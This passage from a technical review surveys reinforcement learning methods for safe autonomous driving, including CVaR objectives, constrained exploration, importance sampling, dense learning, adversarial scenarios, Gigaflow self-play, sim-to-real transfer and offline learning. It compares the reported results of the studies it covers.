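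A maze experiment demonstrated the problem. The short path to the goal crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts an average of 32 points, twice the reward for reaching the goal. The long path gives better results in the worst 5% of episodes. During training, the standard method took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch. But it learns only from the worst 5%, and none of the long-path episodes were among them, so it never learned to prefer that path. Larger batches don't help, because the long-path episodes still fall outside the worst 5%.

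The remedy has two parts. First, the algorithm begins with α = 1, which is ordinary training on all episodes, and lowers α to its target over the first 80% of training. In the maze, this gradual change alone led the agent to the short path, because early training rewarded good averages. Second, the algorithm learns which conditions produce bad returns and simulates them more often, weighting the episodes to correct for the change. The agent can then learn from its successes under bad conditions. In theory, drawing episodes directly from the worst 1% would cut the variance of the gradient by a factor of at least 100.

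Another test of the method used a driving game in which a car follows an erratic leader for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds the leader picks an action at random, with a 0.2% chance of an emergency stop. The agent sees the leader with a delay of 0.7 seconds and loses points for colliding, falling too far behind or leaving its lane. With α at 1%, the standard CVaR method learns from only the worst four episodes in each batch of 400. It failed to learn a reasonable policy and did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR, the measure it optimizes. The new method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines. Its car kept a longer distance from the leader, used the accelerator and brake less, and avoided the rare accidents that the ordinarily trained car had.

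An emergency stop occurred in about 4% of drives, though, or 16 times per batch. A hazard that occurs once in a million drives would probably not come up in the 200,000 drives of training, so the sampler would have no bad returns from which to learn that the hazard matters. The researchers also kept the correcting weights between 1/5 and 5 for stability. The earlier example of oversampled crashes needed a weight of 1/800, so with a weight of 1/5, the agent would train as if crashes were 160 times as common as they are.

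The method also requires control over the conditions, a requirement later researchers have tried to remove. *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen et al., 2025) keeps every episode but counts its return only up to a cap. If the cap is 0.6, a trip with a return of 0.9 counts as 0.6, while a crash's lower return is unchanged. The paper proves that this gives the same best policy as CVaR when the cap equals the best policy's cutoff, q_α. That value isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it from recent episodes. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) adds an objective based on the quantiles in the tail, which lets the policy learn step by step from all the data. Both methods make better use of ordinary trips, but a batch with no crashes still contains no information about how to avoid one.

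### Constrained exploration at simulated junctions

Li and colleagues built a driving algorithm, COX-Q, around a safety limit and tested it in SMARTS, a simulator in which other vehicles react to the agent's car. Like DQN, COX-Q learns from stored steps, but it chooses continuous amounts of acceleration and steering.

Algorithms of this kind often explore optimistically. They estimate how high an action's return could plausibly be and shift the car's actions toward higher estimates. If entering a gap faster might raise the return, the agent tries it, even when the cost critic predicts danger. COX-Q checks whether this shift would also raise the predicted cost. If so, it removes the conflicting part, so that the exploratory action should improve at least one of the two without worsening the other. It also shortens the shift if the predicted cost would exceed the limit. To make the cost predictions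 more reliable, five critics each learn a distribution of costs rather than an average.

The car had to overtake a slow vehicle on a highway, turn left at an intersection without traffic lights, and do the same at a T-junction. It earned 1 point per metre and 30 for reaching its goal. Every kind of unsafe event had the same safety cost of 10. The researchers trained each method for 512,000 steps and tested it on 2,000 episodes per scenario. Each cell for a scenario shows collisions, then episodes in which the car ran out of time:

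| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe events in training, all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 331 / 0 | 183 / 0 | 195 / 0 | 14,179 |
| SACLag (stored steps, multiplier) | 194 / 2 | 33 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 5,290 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 186 / 1 | 23 / 1 | 36 / 17 | 3,958 |
| ORAC (optimistic exploration) | 97 / 887 | 18 / 12 | 28 / 86 | 10,641 |
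| COX-Q | 99 / 0 | 12 / 0 | 21 / 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q's clearest advantage is over ORAC, the method most like it. Their collision counts are close enough that the difference could be due to chance, but ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking episodes and had more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. CAL had slightly fewer of those events than COX-Q but nearly twice as many collisions in the tests. These results come from a single training run per method, which is a serious weakness because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between runs.

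The researchers set the cost limit at 0.01 per episode, which at a cost of 10 per event allows one unsafe event in 1,000 episodes. COX-Q had one in 143 at the intersection, one in 95 at the T-junction and one in 19 when overtaking. No method met the limit in any scenario. The researchers intended this, because they wanted the cost to stay above the limit so that the agent would keep trying to reduce it. But a limit that the policy never meets works mostly as a rising penalty, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means the constraint can't be satisfied. Since every baseline also used a multiplier, the experiment doesn't show whether a limit works better than a good fixed penalty.

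The overtaking result is partly due to the simulator, SMARTS. Other vehicles in it change lanes instantly and without signalling, so some collisions may have been very hard to avoid.

### Limiting predicted harm to everyone on the road

A direct comparison between a limit and a penalty comes from Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*. Their system, EthicAR, limits predicted risk, which they define as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from the car's planned path and the predicted paths of everyone nearby. The harm to each party depends on the relative speed and on the masses involved:

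effective speed for A = relative speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the effective speed is 9.5 m/s for the pedestrian and 0.5 m/s for the car. The safety cost then combines the average risk, the inequality of risk between road users and the worst possible harm. A "selfish" version counts only the risk to the agent's own car.

Even predicted risk was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. Li and Okhrin therefore used prioritised replay, in which the agent retrains more often on stored steps that its critics predicted badly. Their version uses the errors in both reward and cost, and gives the larger one more weight. If the cost error is five times the reward error, it gets five-sixths of the weight. The agent therefore trains on rare, badly predicted dangers far more often than it would if it sampled all stored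 steps equally.

They trained the agent for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. An ordinary agent received the same reward without the risk cost, and another had the cost subtracted from its reward as a fixed penalty. Two more versions had a limit but lacked either prioritised replay or the network's memory of previous steps. The table gives the average predicted risk to other road users under the version of the cost that counts everyone:

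| Training method | Limit 1.0 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.398 | – | – |
| Risk cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | – | – |
| Limit, no prioritised replay | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.165 |
| Limit, no memory | 0.166 | 0.145 | 0.213 |
| EthicAR | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.071 |

(The first two methods have no limit, so each has only one result.)

At the strictest limit, EthicAR's risk was less than half that of the fixed-penalty version. EthicAR was also the only version whose risk fell each time the limit was tightened. Without prioritised replay to help the agent learn from rare dangers, the limit did about as well as the fixed penalty, and tightening it made the results slightly worse. Li and Okhrin report only one weighting of the fixed penalty, so a larger one might have narrowed the gap with EthicAR.

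Protecting others did not always put the passengers at greater risk. With a limit of 0.6, the agent that considered everyone had a lower risk to its own car (0.029) than the selfish agent did (0.041), though at a limit of 1.0 the order was reversed. In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a narrow road with congested oncoming traffic. The ordinary agent tried to squeeze past the cyclist, while EthicAR stayed behind.

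The main results measure predicted risk rather than collisions. The agent was trained to reduce that same prediction, so a policy that exploited errors in it would also look safe. As a partial check, Li and Okhrin counted moments when the time to collision was below two seconds and the predicted risk to others was above 0.25. EthicAR had only a few, and the ordinary agent had many more. But 75 scenarios are too few to measure crash rates as low as those of human drivers.

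### Choosing between a penalty, a limit and a tail measure

A fixed penalty suits things that people would trade against each other, such as comfort, energy use and a few seconds of delay. Ramirez and colleagues also recommend it for indirect measures with no clear threshold. Many near-miss formulas fall into this group, since it is hard to say how many times per hour a car may come within two seconds of a collision. One way to find a limit would be to measure how often careful human drivers come that close on the same roads.

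A constraint is better than a penalty when the car has to meet a set level and the event is common enough to measure during training. "No more crashes than a human driver" sets a level, but crashes are too rare to measure during training. A developer can still use it as the standard for the finished policy, while training with a limit on near misses or predicted risk. If tests then show too many crashes, the training limit may need tightening.

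CVaR helps most when bad trips differ in severity, or when they come from conditions that the developer can simulate more often. Results depend heavily on α. If crashes are more common than α and all have the same return, the standard method learns nothing, so α has to start high and decrease as the policy improves. If crashes are far rarer than α, training mostly goes toward improving slow and uncomfortable trips.

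## Making rare hazards common in training

Whatever its training objective, an agent can learn to avoid only the dangers it encounters. In a simulator, the developer can control how often those dangers occur, for example by having pedestrians step out on every street or the car ahead brake hard every minute. The difficulty is doing this without producing a policy that drives as if these events were just as common on real streets.

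### Importance sampling

Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 1 of every 100,000 encounters, and the policy crashes in 20% of those cases. Its true crash rate is 0.00001 × 0.2, or 2 per million encounters. A developer who simulates 10,000 encounters at the natural frequency has about a 90% chance of seeing no hard braking by the car ahead.

With importance sampling, the developer simulates hard braking far more often, say in 10% of the 10,000 encounters. That gives 1,000 cases of hard braking and about 200 crashes. Each crash then gets a weight, which is the true probability of hard braking divided by the simulated one:

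weight = 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001

estimated crash rate = (200 × 0.0001) / 10,000 = 0.000002

This is the true rate of 2 per million. Getting 200 crashes at the natural frequency would take 100 million encounters. (Encounters without hard braking get a weight of about 1.11, because the simulator now shows slightly too few of them.)

In training, the same weight multiplies the update from each encounter. With a collision penalty of 80,000 points, these crashes lower the average return by 0.16 points per encounter. At their natural frequency, they add a variance of about 0.000002 × 80,000², or 12,800. With importance sampling, crashes happen in 2% of encounters, but each counts as a loss of only 8 points, so the average loss is still 0.16 points. The variance falls to about 0.02 × 8², or 1.3, which is 10,000 times smaller.

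If the developer drops the weights, the agent trains for a different world:

| | Natural frequency | 10% hard braking, with weights | 10% hard braking, no weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard braking per 10,000 encounters | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Crashes per 10,000 encounters | 0.02 | 200 | 200 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Crash rate the agent trains for | 2 per million | 2 per million | 20,000 per million |

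Suppose each trip includes one such encounter, and the policy earns a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 80,000 for crashing. At the natural frequency, driving scores higher than parking even if the policy crashes every time the car ahead brakes hard. Without the weights, driving scores higher only if the policy crashes in fewer than 1 in 8,000 of those cases. A policy that crashes more often than that learns to stay parked, or to hang so far back that other cars keep cutting in. Liu and Feng warn that a car can become overcautious in the same way when its prediction software overestimates how often other drivers do something dangerous.

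Dropping the weights has nearly the same effect as multiplying the penalty for these crashes by 10,000. A developer who prefers to train without weights can therefore divide that penalty by 10,000, from 80,000 to 8. So a penalty that looks tiny may be adequate in a simulator full of hazards.

Importance sampling works well when the simulator changes one thing, such as the braking of one car. When it changes many things, each episode's weight is the product of many ratios, and a few episodes get most of the total weight. If other drivers make 100 independent choices during a drive, each with natural odds of 50:50, and the simulator shifts each one to 60:40, the effective number of episodes falls by a factor of 59 by a standard measure. With 200 choices, the factor is 3,500. Liu and Feng note that this exponential growth has restricted most such methods to short scenes with few road users.

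The developer also has to know which hazards to make more common. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in safety testing, where engineers use a stand-in model of the car to decide which situations are dangerous. If the real car has a weakness that the stand-in lacks, the simulator rarely tests it, and the estimated crash rate comes out too low. To correct this, they combine several stand-ins and adjust the mixture as results come in. In training, a similar mismatch would leave the agent without practice in some hazards, and the developer could not detect this from the weighted crash rate.

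### Dense reinforcement learning

Even a drive that includes a hazard is mostly uneventful. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uneventful, or "uncritical", steps and joins the remaining ones together.

For example, a one-minute drive might have 600 steps. A van cuts in at step 300, and the danger lasts for 20 steps. At step 580 the van brakes, and the car hits it at step 600. Ordinary training uses all 600 steps, while dense training keeps only the 40 dangerous ones and treats step 580 as if it came directly after step 320. In a value-based method, the crash penalty then has to pass back through 40 steps instead of 600. If a drive has no dangerous steps, dense training discards it.

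The method needs a rule for deciding which steps are critical. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used an estimate of the chance of a crash within a short time, such as one second. They designed the estimate to err on the high side, so that the algorithm would keep some harmless steps rather than throw away dangerous ones.

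Feng and colleagues trained the traffic around the car under test to expose the car's weaknesses. They didn't train the car itself, so their study isn't evidence that dense learning produces safer drivers.

In their first experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car and earned 20 points whenever that car crashed and nothing otherwise. They trained it with PPO twice, once on all the data (the ordinary version) and once on only the critical steps (the dense version). The dense version discarded 80.5% of episodes completely and 99.3% of all steps. By a theorem much like the one behind the curse of rarity, this should cut the variance of the policy gradient by about 99.3%, or roughly 140-fold. The dense version learned to cause crashes, while the ordinary version made no progress.

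The second experiment added importance sampling to estimate the car's true crash rate, which can't be found by simply causing as many crashes as possible. Most vehicles drove as people do in recorded traffic, and only selected vehicles at selected moments made a hostile move, with a probability the network had learned. This kept the number of altered choices small, which avoided most of the problem with multiplied weights.

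Feng and colleagues simulated a car driving on 400 metres of two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.0000158% of tests with natural traffic and in 0.321% with the trained traffic, about 20,000 times as often. At those rates, their 234 million tests in natural traffic contained only about 37 crashes, while 3.15 million tests in trained traffic contained about 10,000. After weighting, the two results agreed within the precision of the tests. Reaching the same precision took 190 million tests in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 in trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks, with simulated vehicles around it that its software treated as real.

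The study left training the car itself to future work. The traffic network's reward was zero except at a crash, so removing uneventful steps removed no reward. A driving policy usually earns reward for progress at every step, so a developer applying the method to one has to add the reward from removed steps to the steps that remain. Otherwise the agent learns from data that includes the dangerous moments but almost none of the reward for progress.

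University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes a later study at the same university that trained the car itself, using both crashes and near misses. It reports a 90% improvement in safety performance at the university's test track. Henry Liu, who directs the track, says near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so including them gives the agent far more to learn from. He also describes a "seesaw problem", in which training a car to handle one danger brings out another, sometimes one that had never appeared before. The university's account gives no crash rates and doesn't define the 90%, so the result is hard to compare with others.

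### Hazards generated to suit the policy

Simulating more of a hazard that the policy already handles, such as hard braking, may waste training time. Adversarial training therefore generates hazards aimed at the current policy's weaknesses. An attacker changes the behaviour of other road users to lower the policy's return, while the policy learns to raise it. A curriculum controls which scenes the policy practises and in what order.

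One objection is that the attacker succeeds most easily by making crashes unavoidable. If a truck in the next lane swerves into the car's door within a fifth of a second, then braking, accelerating and steering all end in the same crash with the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. Worse, the agent may become timid and learn to avoid these attacks by never driving beside a truck or by hardly moving.

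Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tried to remove attacks that were impossible to avoid. For each nine-second scene recorded by Waymo, a neural network proposed 32 paths that one nearby vehicle might take, and the algorithm picked the one most likely to make the current policy crash. A path counted as solvable if a rule-based expert driver facing it finished at least 85% of the route without a collision. The researchers retrained the network to propose solvable paths more often, which raised the solvable share from 96.05% to 99.87%. The average minimum time to collision stayed at 0.58 seconds, so the attacks remained about as close.

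The expert only approximately identifies which scenes a driver could survive. It is given every vehicle's exact future path, so it can survive some scenes that no real driver could foresee. But it can respond to emergencies only by braking or accelerating, so it may reject scenes that a driver could survive by swerving.

The second part of the system picks which scenes to practise. Every 25,000 steps, another network predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene. Its inputs include the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which characterise how it drives. The algorithm then draws scenes in proportion to their predicted chance of failure.

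That rule makes it more important to remove impossible scenes, because the policy always fails in them and so their weight stays high. Suppose 4% of scenes are impossible and the policy succeeds in 85% of the others. With accurate predictions, the impossible scenes would take up 22% of training. If only 0.13% were impossible, they would take up less than 1%.

Mei and colleagues trained each version on 382 scenes and tested it on 98 others, both as recorded and with attacks. The ± figures show the spread between training runs:

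| Training scenes | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, with attacks | Route completed, normal traffic | Steps to get below 16% crashes in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 73.7% | not reached |
| With attacks of any kind | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 75.7% | 950,000 |
| With solvable attacks | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 77.8% | 693,000 |
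| With solvable attacks, chosen by predicted failure | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 79.3% | 564,000 |

The full system crashed 26% less often in normal traffic than the version trained on attacks of any kind, and its crash rate fell below 16% in 41% fewer steps. The gain from solvable attacks alone is less certain, because they lowered the crash rate in normal traffic by 1.2 percentage points, less than the spread between runs. Choosing scenes by predicted failure lowered it by another 3 points. Two simpler curricula, one based on a fixed difficulty score and one on the policy's past results, did no better in normal traffic than random selection.

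These results give little sign of timidity. The policy that trained on attacks of any kind completed slightly more of its route than the one that trained on none. But only 4% of those attacks were impossible, and crashes also cut routes short, so the drop in crashes could hide a small increase in caution. The objection may be much more serious for attackers that produce a larger share of impossible scenes.

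Solvable attacks could also make a policy overcautious if they are too common in training. From the middle of training onwards, the algorithm generated a new attack in 90% of episodes, without weights to correct for how often such attacks happen in real driving. This did no visible harm to a policy that still crashed in more than one normal scene in ten. A policy close to human safety has much less to gain from extra caution, so a developer might finish its training with such weights or with a realistic mix of scenes.

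In *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker a different goal, which was to make a scene more dangerous than the original. The attacker can change the speeds and starting times of up to eight road users, as well as the car's own starting position or speed. The algorithm runs the same policy with the same random numbers in the original and changed scenes, and scores the danger in each run from time to collision, distances, collisions and departures from the road. The attacker's reward is the difference between the two scores, so picking a scene that was already dangerous does not raise its reward. After 2 million simulated miles, the agent's score for avoiding collisions reached a level that ordinary PPO took 4 million miles to reach.

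The study's system limits how much the attacker can change but doesn't check whether a crash is avoidable. A more serious problem is that, in the table comparing the full method with simpler versions, three rows have the same 18 numbers that another table reports for three other teams' systems. At least one of the tables must be wrong, so the comparison is not evidence that adapting attacks to the policy helps. The learning-speed result comes from separate measurements, but the error makes it less trustworthy too.

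### Self-play and Gigaflow

In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the agent, so nobody has to script hazards or train a separate attacker. When the policy is bad, the copies cut each other off and block intersections. They drive better as the policy improves.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple tried this with Gigaflow, a simulator they built that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls every road user. In less than ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors, the network drove 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. Human drivers would have about 1,900 police-reported crashes and ten deaths over that distance.

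The scale mattered because some skills appeared late. In a test where several highway lanes narrowed to one, cars with 100 million steps of training drove out of their lanes and crashed. They began to merge after 5 billion steps and merged reliably after 100 billion. Unprotected left turns and U-turns at a road closure became reliable only after a trillion steps, at the end of training.

A road user earns 1 point for reaching its goal and 1 for each of up to three waypoints on the way. The penalty for a collision is

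α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

where α is a random number between 0 and 3 that each road user gets at the start of an episode. At 10 m/s, a collision therefore costs between 1 and 4 points. Leaving the road costs up to 3 points, and crossing a stop line at a red light up to 1. The weights for comfort and lane-keeping also vary.

These penalties are tiny by the break-even formula. With a penalty of 4 and a reward of 1 for arriving, driving is worthwhile at any crash probability below 20%. Two things probably explain why the trained policy still crashed so rarely. In a simulator where everyone's position is known, avoiding a collision often delays a car by only a second or two, so safety and progress seldom conflict. The hazards were also far more common than on real roads, which has the same effect as a larger penalty. Hazards would have to be 16,000 times as common as in reality to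 make a penalty of 5 equivalent to one of 80,000, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't report how common they were in training. Discounting reduced the penalties only slightly, since a crash five seconds ahead kept about 98% of its penalty.

Many of the hazards came from the random weights. A driver with α near 0 received only a small penalty for a slow collision, and a few drivers were willing to drive against traffic. Each road user knew its own weights but not anyone else's, so it couldn't tell in advance which of its neighbours were reckless. Sizes were also random, so some road users were like pedestrians and others were large vans. In a fifth of episodes, all traffic lights were off.

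The researchers also added erratic drivers. Up to 5% of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random. The algorithm didn't train on what these drivers did, so the agent learned to cope with them without imitating them.

As in the example without weights, nothing corrected for how common these events were. Gigaflow protects against overcaution differently. The network receives its reward weights as an input, so it learns many driving styles at once. A developer can then set α to 3 for careful driving, or lower it for bolder driving, without retraining. The range is limited to values between 0 and 3 because the agent has practised only with those.

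Even in this traffic, most steps were uneventful, so the algorithm compared what happened at each step with what the critic had predicted and discarded the steps where the difference was small, about 80% of the total. This increased the speed of training from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. It also produced a better driver, as a version without the filter failed to reach up to 5% of its goals in time. The method resembles dense reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need a formula for danger. It also doesn't need to reconnect the remaining steps, because it calculates each step's score from the complete drive before discarding any.

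### What 17.5 years between incidents means

After training, the policy drove an average of 17.5 years, or just over 3 million km, between incidents. An incident was any collision or departure from the road, however minor. That is a stricter standard than a police-reported crash, which an average American driver is in about once every 484,000 km.

The test was much easier than either real traffic or the training, however:

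| | Training | 17.5-year test |
|---|---|---|
| Collision weight α | random, 0 to 3 | 3 for everyone |
| Time between decisions | 0.3 seconds | 0.066 seconds |
| Traffic lights | random timing, some missing | standard timing |
| Random disturbances to the car's motion | yes | none |
| Vehicle width | 0.8 to 3 metres | 1.5 to 2.5 metres |

Every other driver was a careful copy of the same policy, so two cars that met at an intersection had learned the same habits. No road user was as narrow as a pedestrian. Each car also perceived the others as 10 cm larger on every side than they were, which gave it a small safety margin. The simulator gave each car the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so it didn't have to recognise them in camera images. The simulation had no rain, glare or worn brake pads. The figure shows that the policy can coordinate with itself almost without error,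 and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that further work on transfer to reality is needed before any claims about physical roads.

The researchers also tested the policy in 44,097 eight-second scenes based on Waymo's recordings, with a simple driving model controlling the other cars. There were 187 collisions in 98 hours of driving, or about one every half hour. The researchers watched them all and judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. In 42% of the cases, the collision was already in progress when the scene began, and most of the rest came from unavoidable moves by other cars, such as swerving into the policy's car. The five avoidable collisions alone amount to about one every 20 hours, thousands of times the rate in self-play. The comparison is rough because the scenes include many merges and difficult turns, but it suggests that the policy's collision rate depends heavily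 on how the other cars drive.

The policy still beat the best previous systems on that benchmark and two others without having seen any human driving. So the skills it learned through self-play carried over to unfamiliar traffic, even though the incident rate didn't.

Some of the explanations for the remaining failures are less convincing. In CARLA, 20% of the policy's recorded violations came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road without reacting to the car. The researchers argue that avoiding these would take extreme tuning to one artificial scenario, but people on real streets do run out without looking. A policy trained mostly among road users who also lose points for a collision may rely too much on others to cooperate.

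When crash rates are very low, errors in the simulator can cause more crashes than the driver does. Gigaflow's maps had gaps between lanes, some less than a millimetre wide, and driving over one counted as leaving the road. The team repeatedly trained policies to a high standard, watched videos of their crashes, and fixed the bugs they found. Without these fixes, some of the agent's penalties in training would have been for mistakes it hadn't made.

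*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) changes both the collision penalty and the amount of driving. In Gigaflow, even the most careless driver loses 2 points for a collision at 20 m/s, but under the 2026 penalty a driver with a collision weight of zero loses nothing for a collision at any speed. This should give the careful drivers more reckless traffic to practise in.

Hu and colleagues used only about 4 million km of simulated driving, a four-hundredth of Gigaflow's total. The better approach depends on the price of a simulated kilometre. Gigaflow's simulation cost less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole training run cost about $8,000 and there was little reason to be selective. But Gigaflow doesn't generate camera images. If realistic images made each kilometre 1,000 times as expensive, the same run would cost about $8 million, and a developer would have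 good reason to choose hazards more carefully.

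## Exploring without causing real collisions

An agent improves through exploration, which means trying actions whose results it doesn't know yet. On a public road, some of those actions would injure people. Exploration is safe if the agent never enters a state that its developers want to rule out, such as a collision. An agent that starts with no knowledge of what causes collisions can learn it only by colliding. Safe exploration therefore requires knowledge from outside the learning process, as Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*.

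Reinforcement learning agents collide often when they explore without safeguards. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three standard algorithms in a driving simulator for a million steps each. The average number of collisions ranged from 7,440 to 45,120, depending on the algorithm. At ten steps a second, a million steps is about 28 hours of driving, so even the algorithm with the fewest collisions would have crashed about every 13 seconds.

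The outside knowledge can come from a simulator, recorded drives, a human supervisor, or fixed rules that block dangerous actions. Developers tend to consider these sources in roughly that order, and many combine several.

### Training in a simulator

A crash in a simulator uses up only computing time. *CARLA* (2017), which introduced the simulator of that name, reports training an agent for 10 million steps and ending each episode at the first collision. The researchers considered this a small amount of training because runs of hundreds of millions of steps, equivalent to months of driving, were already common.

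The drawback is that the policy learns to drive a simulated car in simulated traffic. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to follow a lane using one camera, both in a simulator and in a real car, so their results help show what carries over. The training settings transferred well, including the discount factor and the number of updates after each episode. But compressing the camera image with a separate network made little difference in the simulator, while in the real car it cut training from 35 episodes to 11. They also had to adjust the random variation in the car's actions to suit the real steering and motors. They trained the real car from scratch rather than reusing the policy learned in the simulator.

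Li, Wang and colleagues list lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise among the differences that make simulator-trained policies drive worse on real roads. A developer can avoid many of the visual differences by giving the policy a simpler description of the scene. In the team's real car, software turned laser-scanner detections into 240 distances to nearby obstacles, much like the input in their simulator. The policy then depends on the detection software, because a cyclist that the software misses doesn't appear in the 240 distances.

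Differences between how the simulated car and the real car move matter more for avoiding collisions. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.1 seconds. From 50 km/h it stops in about 13 metres, so the policy could learn to start braking 15 metres before an obstacle. If the real road is wet and the real brakes respond more slowly, the car might brake at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds. It would then need 28 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at 37 km/h.

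The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies simulator properties such as road friction, brake delay, and the car's weight and steering response from one episode to the next. If braking varies between 3 and 9 m/s², the policy can't rely on a single stopping distance. A policy with a memory of recent steps can estimate the conditions from how the car responded the last time it braked. Without a memory, it has to use one gap for all conditions, and a large collision penalty brings that gap closer to what the worst conditions require. A range wide enough to include ice therefore makes the car too cautious on dry roads, but a narrower range gives no protection on ice.

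In *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018) trained a policy in a realistic rally game with varied road grip, seasons and road shapes. The policy could then drive on tracks it had never seen. They also gave it sequences of real images, but it never controlled a real car, so the study can't show how much the varied grip would help on a real road.

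Other drivers are harder to randomise than friction. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that a simulator can be accurate for one policy and wrong for another. Suppose its crash rate matches reality for an old policy, but a new policy very rarely does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes accidents. If the simulated drivers don't get confused, these accidents won't happen in simulation. Their argument is about testing, but it applies at least as strongly to training, which produces a new policy after every batch and reinforces any behaviour that only simulated drivers tolerate.

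Researchers can also make real crashes cheap by using a small car. *FastRLAP* (Stachowicz, Bhorkar et al., 2023) trained a small remote-controlled car on real courses, where it recovered from its own collisions and learned to drive fast in under 20 minutes. This avoids the simulator's errors, but a policy trained on a toy car can't learn how a 1,500 kg car brakes or how pedestrians react when one approaches.

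### Learning from recorded drives

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded drives, so training can't cause a crash. Unlike plain imitation, it uses a reward for each recorded step, so the agent can learn that some of the recorded actions were mistakes.

The danger of training offline is that nothing corrects a wrong value estimate. Suppose the recordings contain thousands of cases of following a truck and none of swerving onto the verge at 80 km/h. The critic still gives the swerve a value, because a neural network produces an output for any input. If that value is too high, training makes the swerve more likely. In a simulator, the agent would then try the swerve, crash and lower the estimate, but offline the agent can't try it, so the estimate stays too high.

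Overestimation gets worse when a policy has more actions to choose from. If a critic rates 4,096 possible paths and its errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 point, its rating of the most overrated path will be about 3.6 points too high on average. A policy that chooses the highest-rated path tends to choose one that is overrated.

In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL*, Noguchi and Yamamoto (2025) of Toyota trained a driving policy offline, on a fixed dataset, because photorealistic simulation takes a lot of computation. They could then change the reward without running the simulator again to collect more data. The policy saw only camera images and the car's own motion, and it chose among 4,096 paths. It lost 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road or route, and a little for straying from what a human would have done.

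The remedy is to pull the policy towards a "pseudo-expert". When a recorded car is somewhere the human driver never was, the algorithm finds the two nearest points on the human's route and blends the paths the human took from them. It then picks whichever of the 4,096 paths is most similar to the blend. Training raises the probability of both that path and the paths that the critic rates highly.

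They tested the policies in 137 ordinary scenes and 20 hazardous ones, in which another vehicle approached from the front or side or stood in the way:

| Training | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Drives with a collision, ordinary scenes | Drives with a collision, hazardous scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the pseudo-expert, no rewards | 31.8% | 66.4% | 38.2% |
| Offline learning alone | 21.6% | not given | 87.3% |
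| Offline learning, imitating the recorded cars | 16.0% | 69.3% | 17.9% |
| Offline learning, imitating the pseudo-expert | 52.8% | 51.1% | 29.9% |
| The same, with random driving in the data | 72.0% | 35.8% | 74.7% |

With nothing to keep its actions close to sensible ones, the policy crashed in 87.3% of the hazardous drives, about as often as ordinary imitation-trained systems. Adding the pseudo-expert reduced the crash rate to 29.9%. Having the policy imitate the recorded cars instead reduced the rate even further, but made the policy so cautious that it completed only 16% of its route.

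The last row shows how much the results depend on the recordings. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that the policy learned to keep going even when it should have stopped, because driving straight on looked excellent compared with thousands of random swerves. The size of the penalty also mattered. With a slightly stronger pull towards the pseudo-expert, penalties of 5, 10 and 20 points led to collisions in 46%, 28% and 37% of hazardous drives.

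A policy that crashes in half of its ordinary drives is far from ready for the road, but the comparison is good evidence that overestimating the value of actions is a serious problem in offline learning. The study also leaves open where real recordings of crashes would come from. Its collisions came from a simulator, where the researchers added random noise to the paths of imitation-trained policies. Offline learning avoids causing new crashes, but it still needs recordings of past ones, and recordings of careful human drivers contain almost none.

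### A human who takes over

If the car has to learn on a real road, a person who can take the wheel is the obvious protection. Kendall and colleagues put a safety driver in a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The agent received a reward equal to its forward speed, and the episode ended when the driver intervened. Apart from discounting, the return was therefore the distance the car covered on its own. The researchers didn't need a map or a formula for good lane position.

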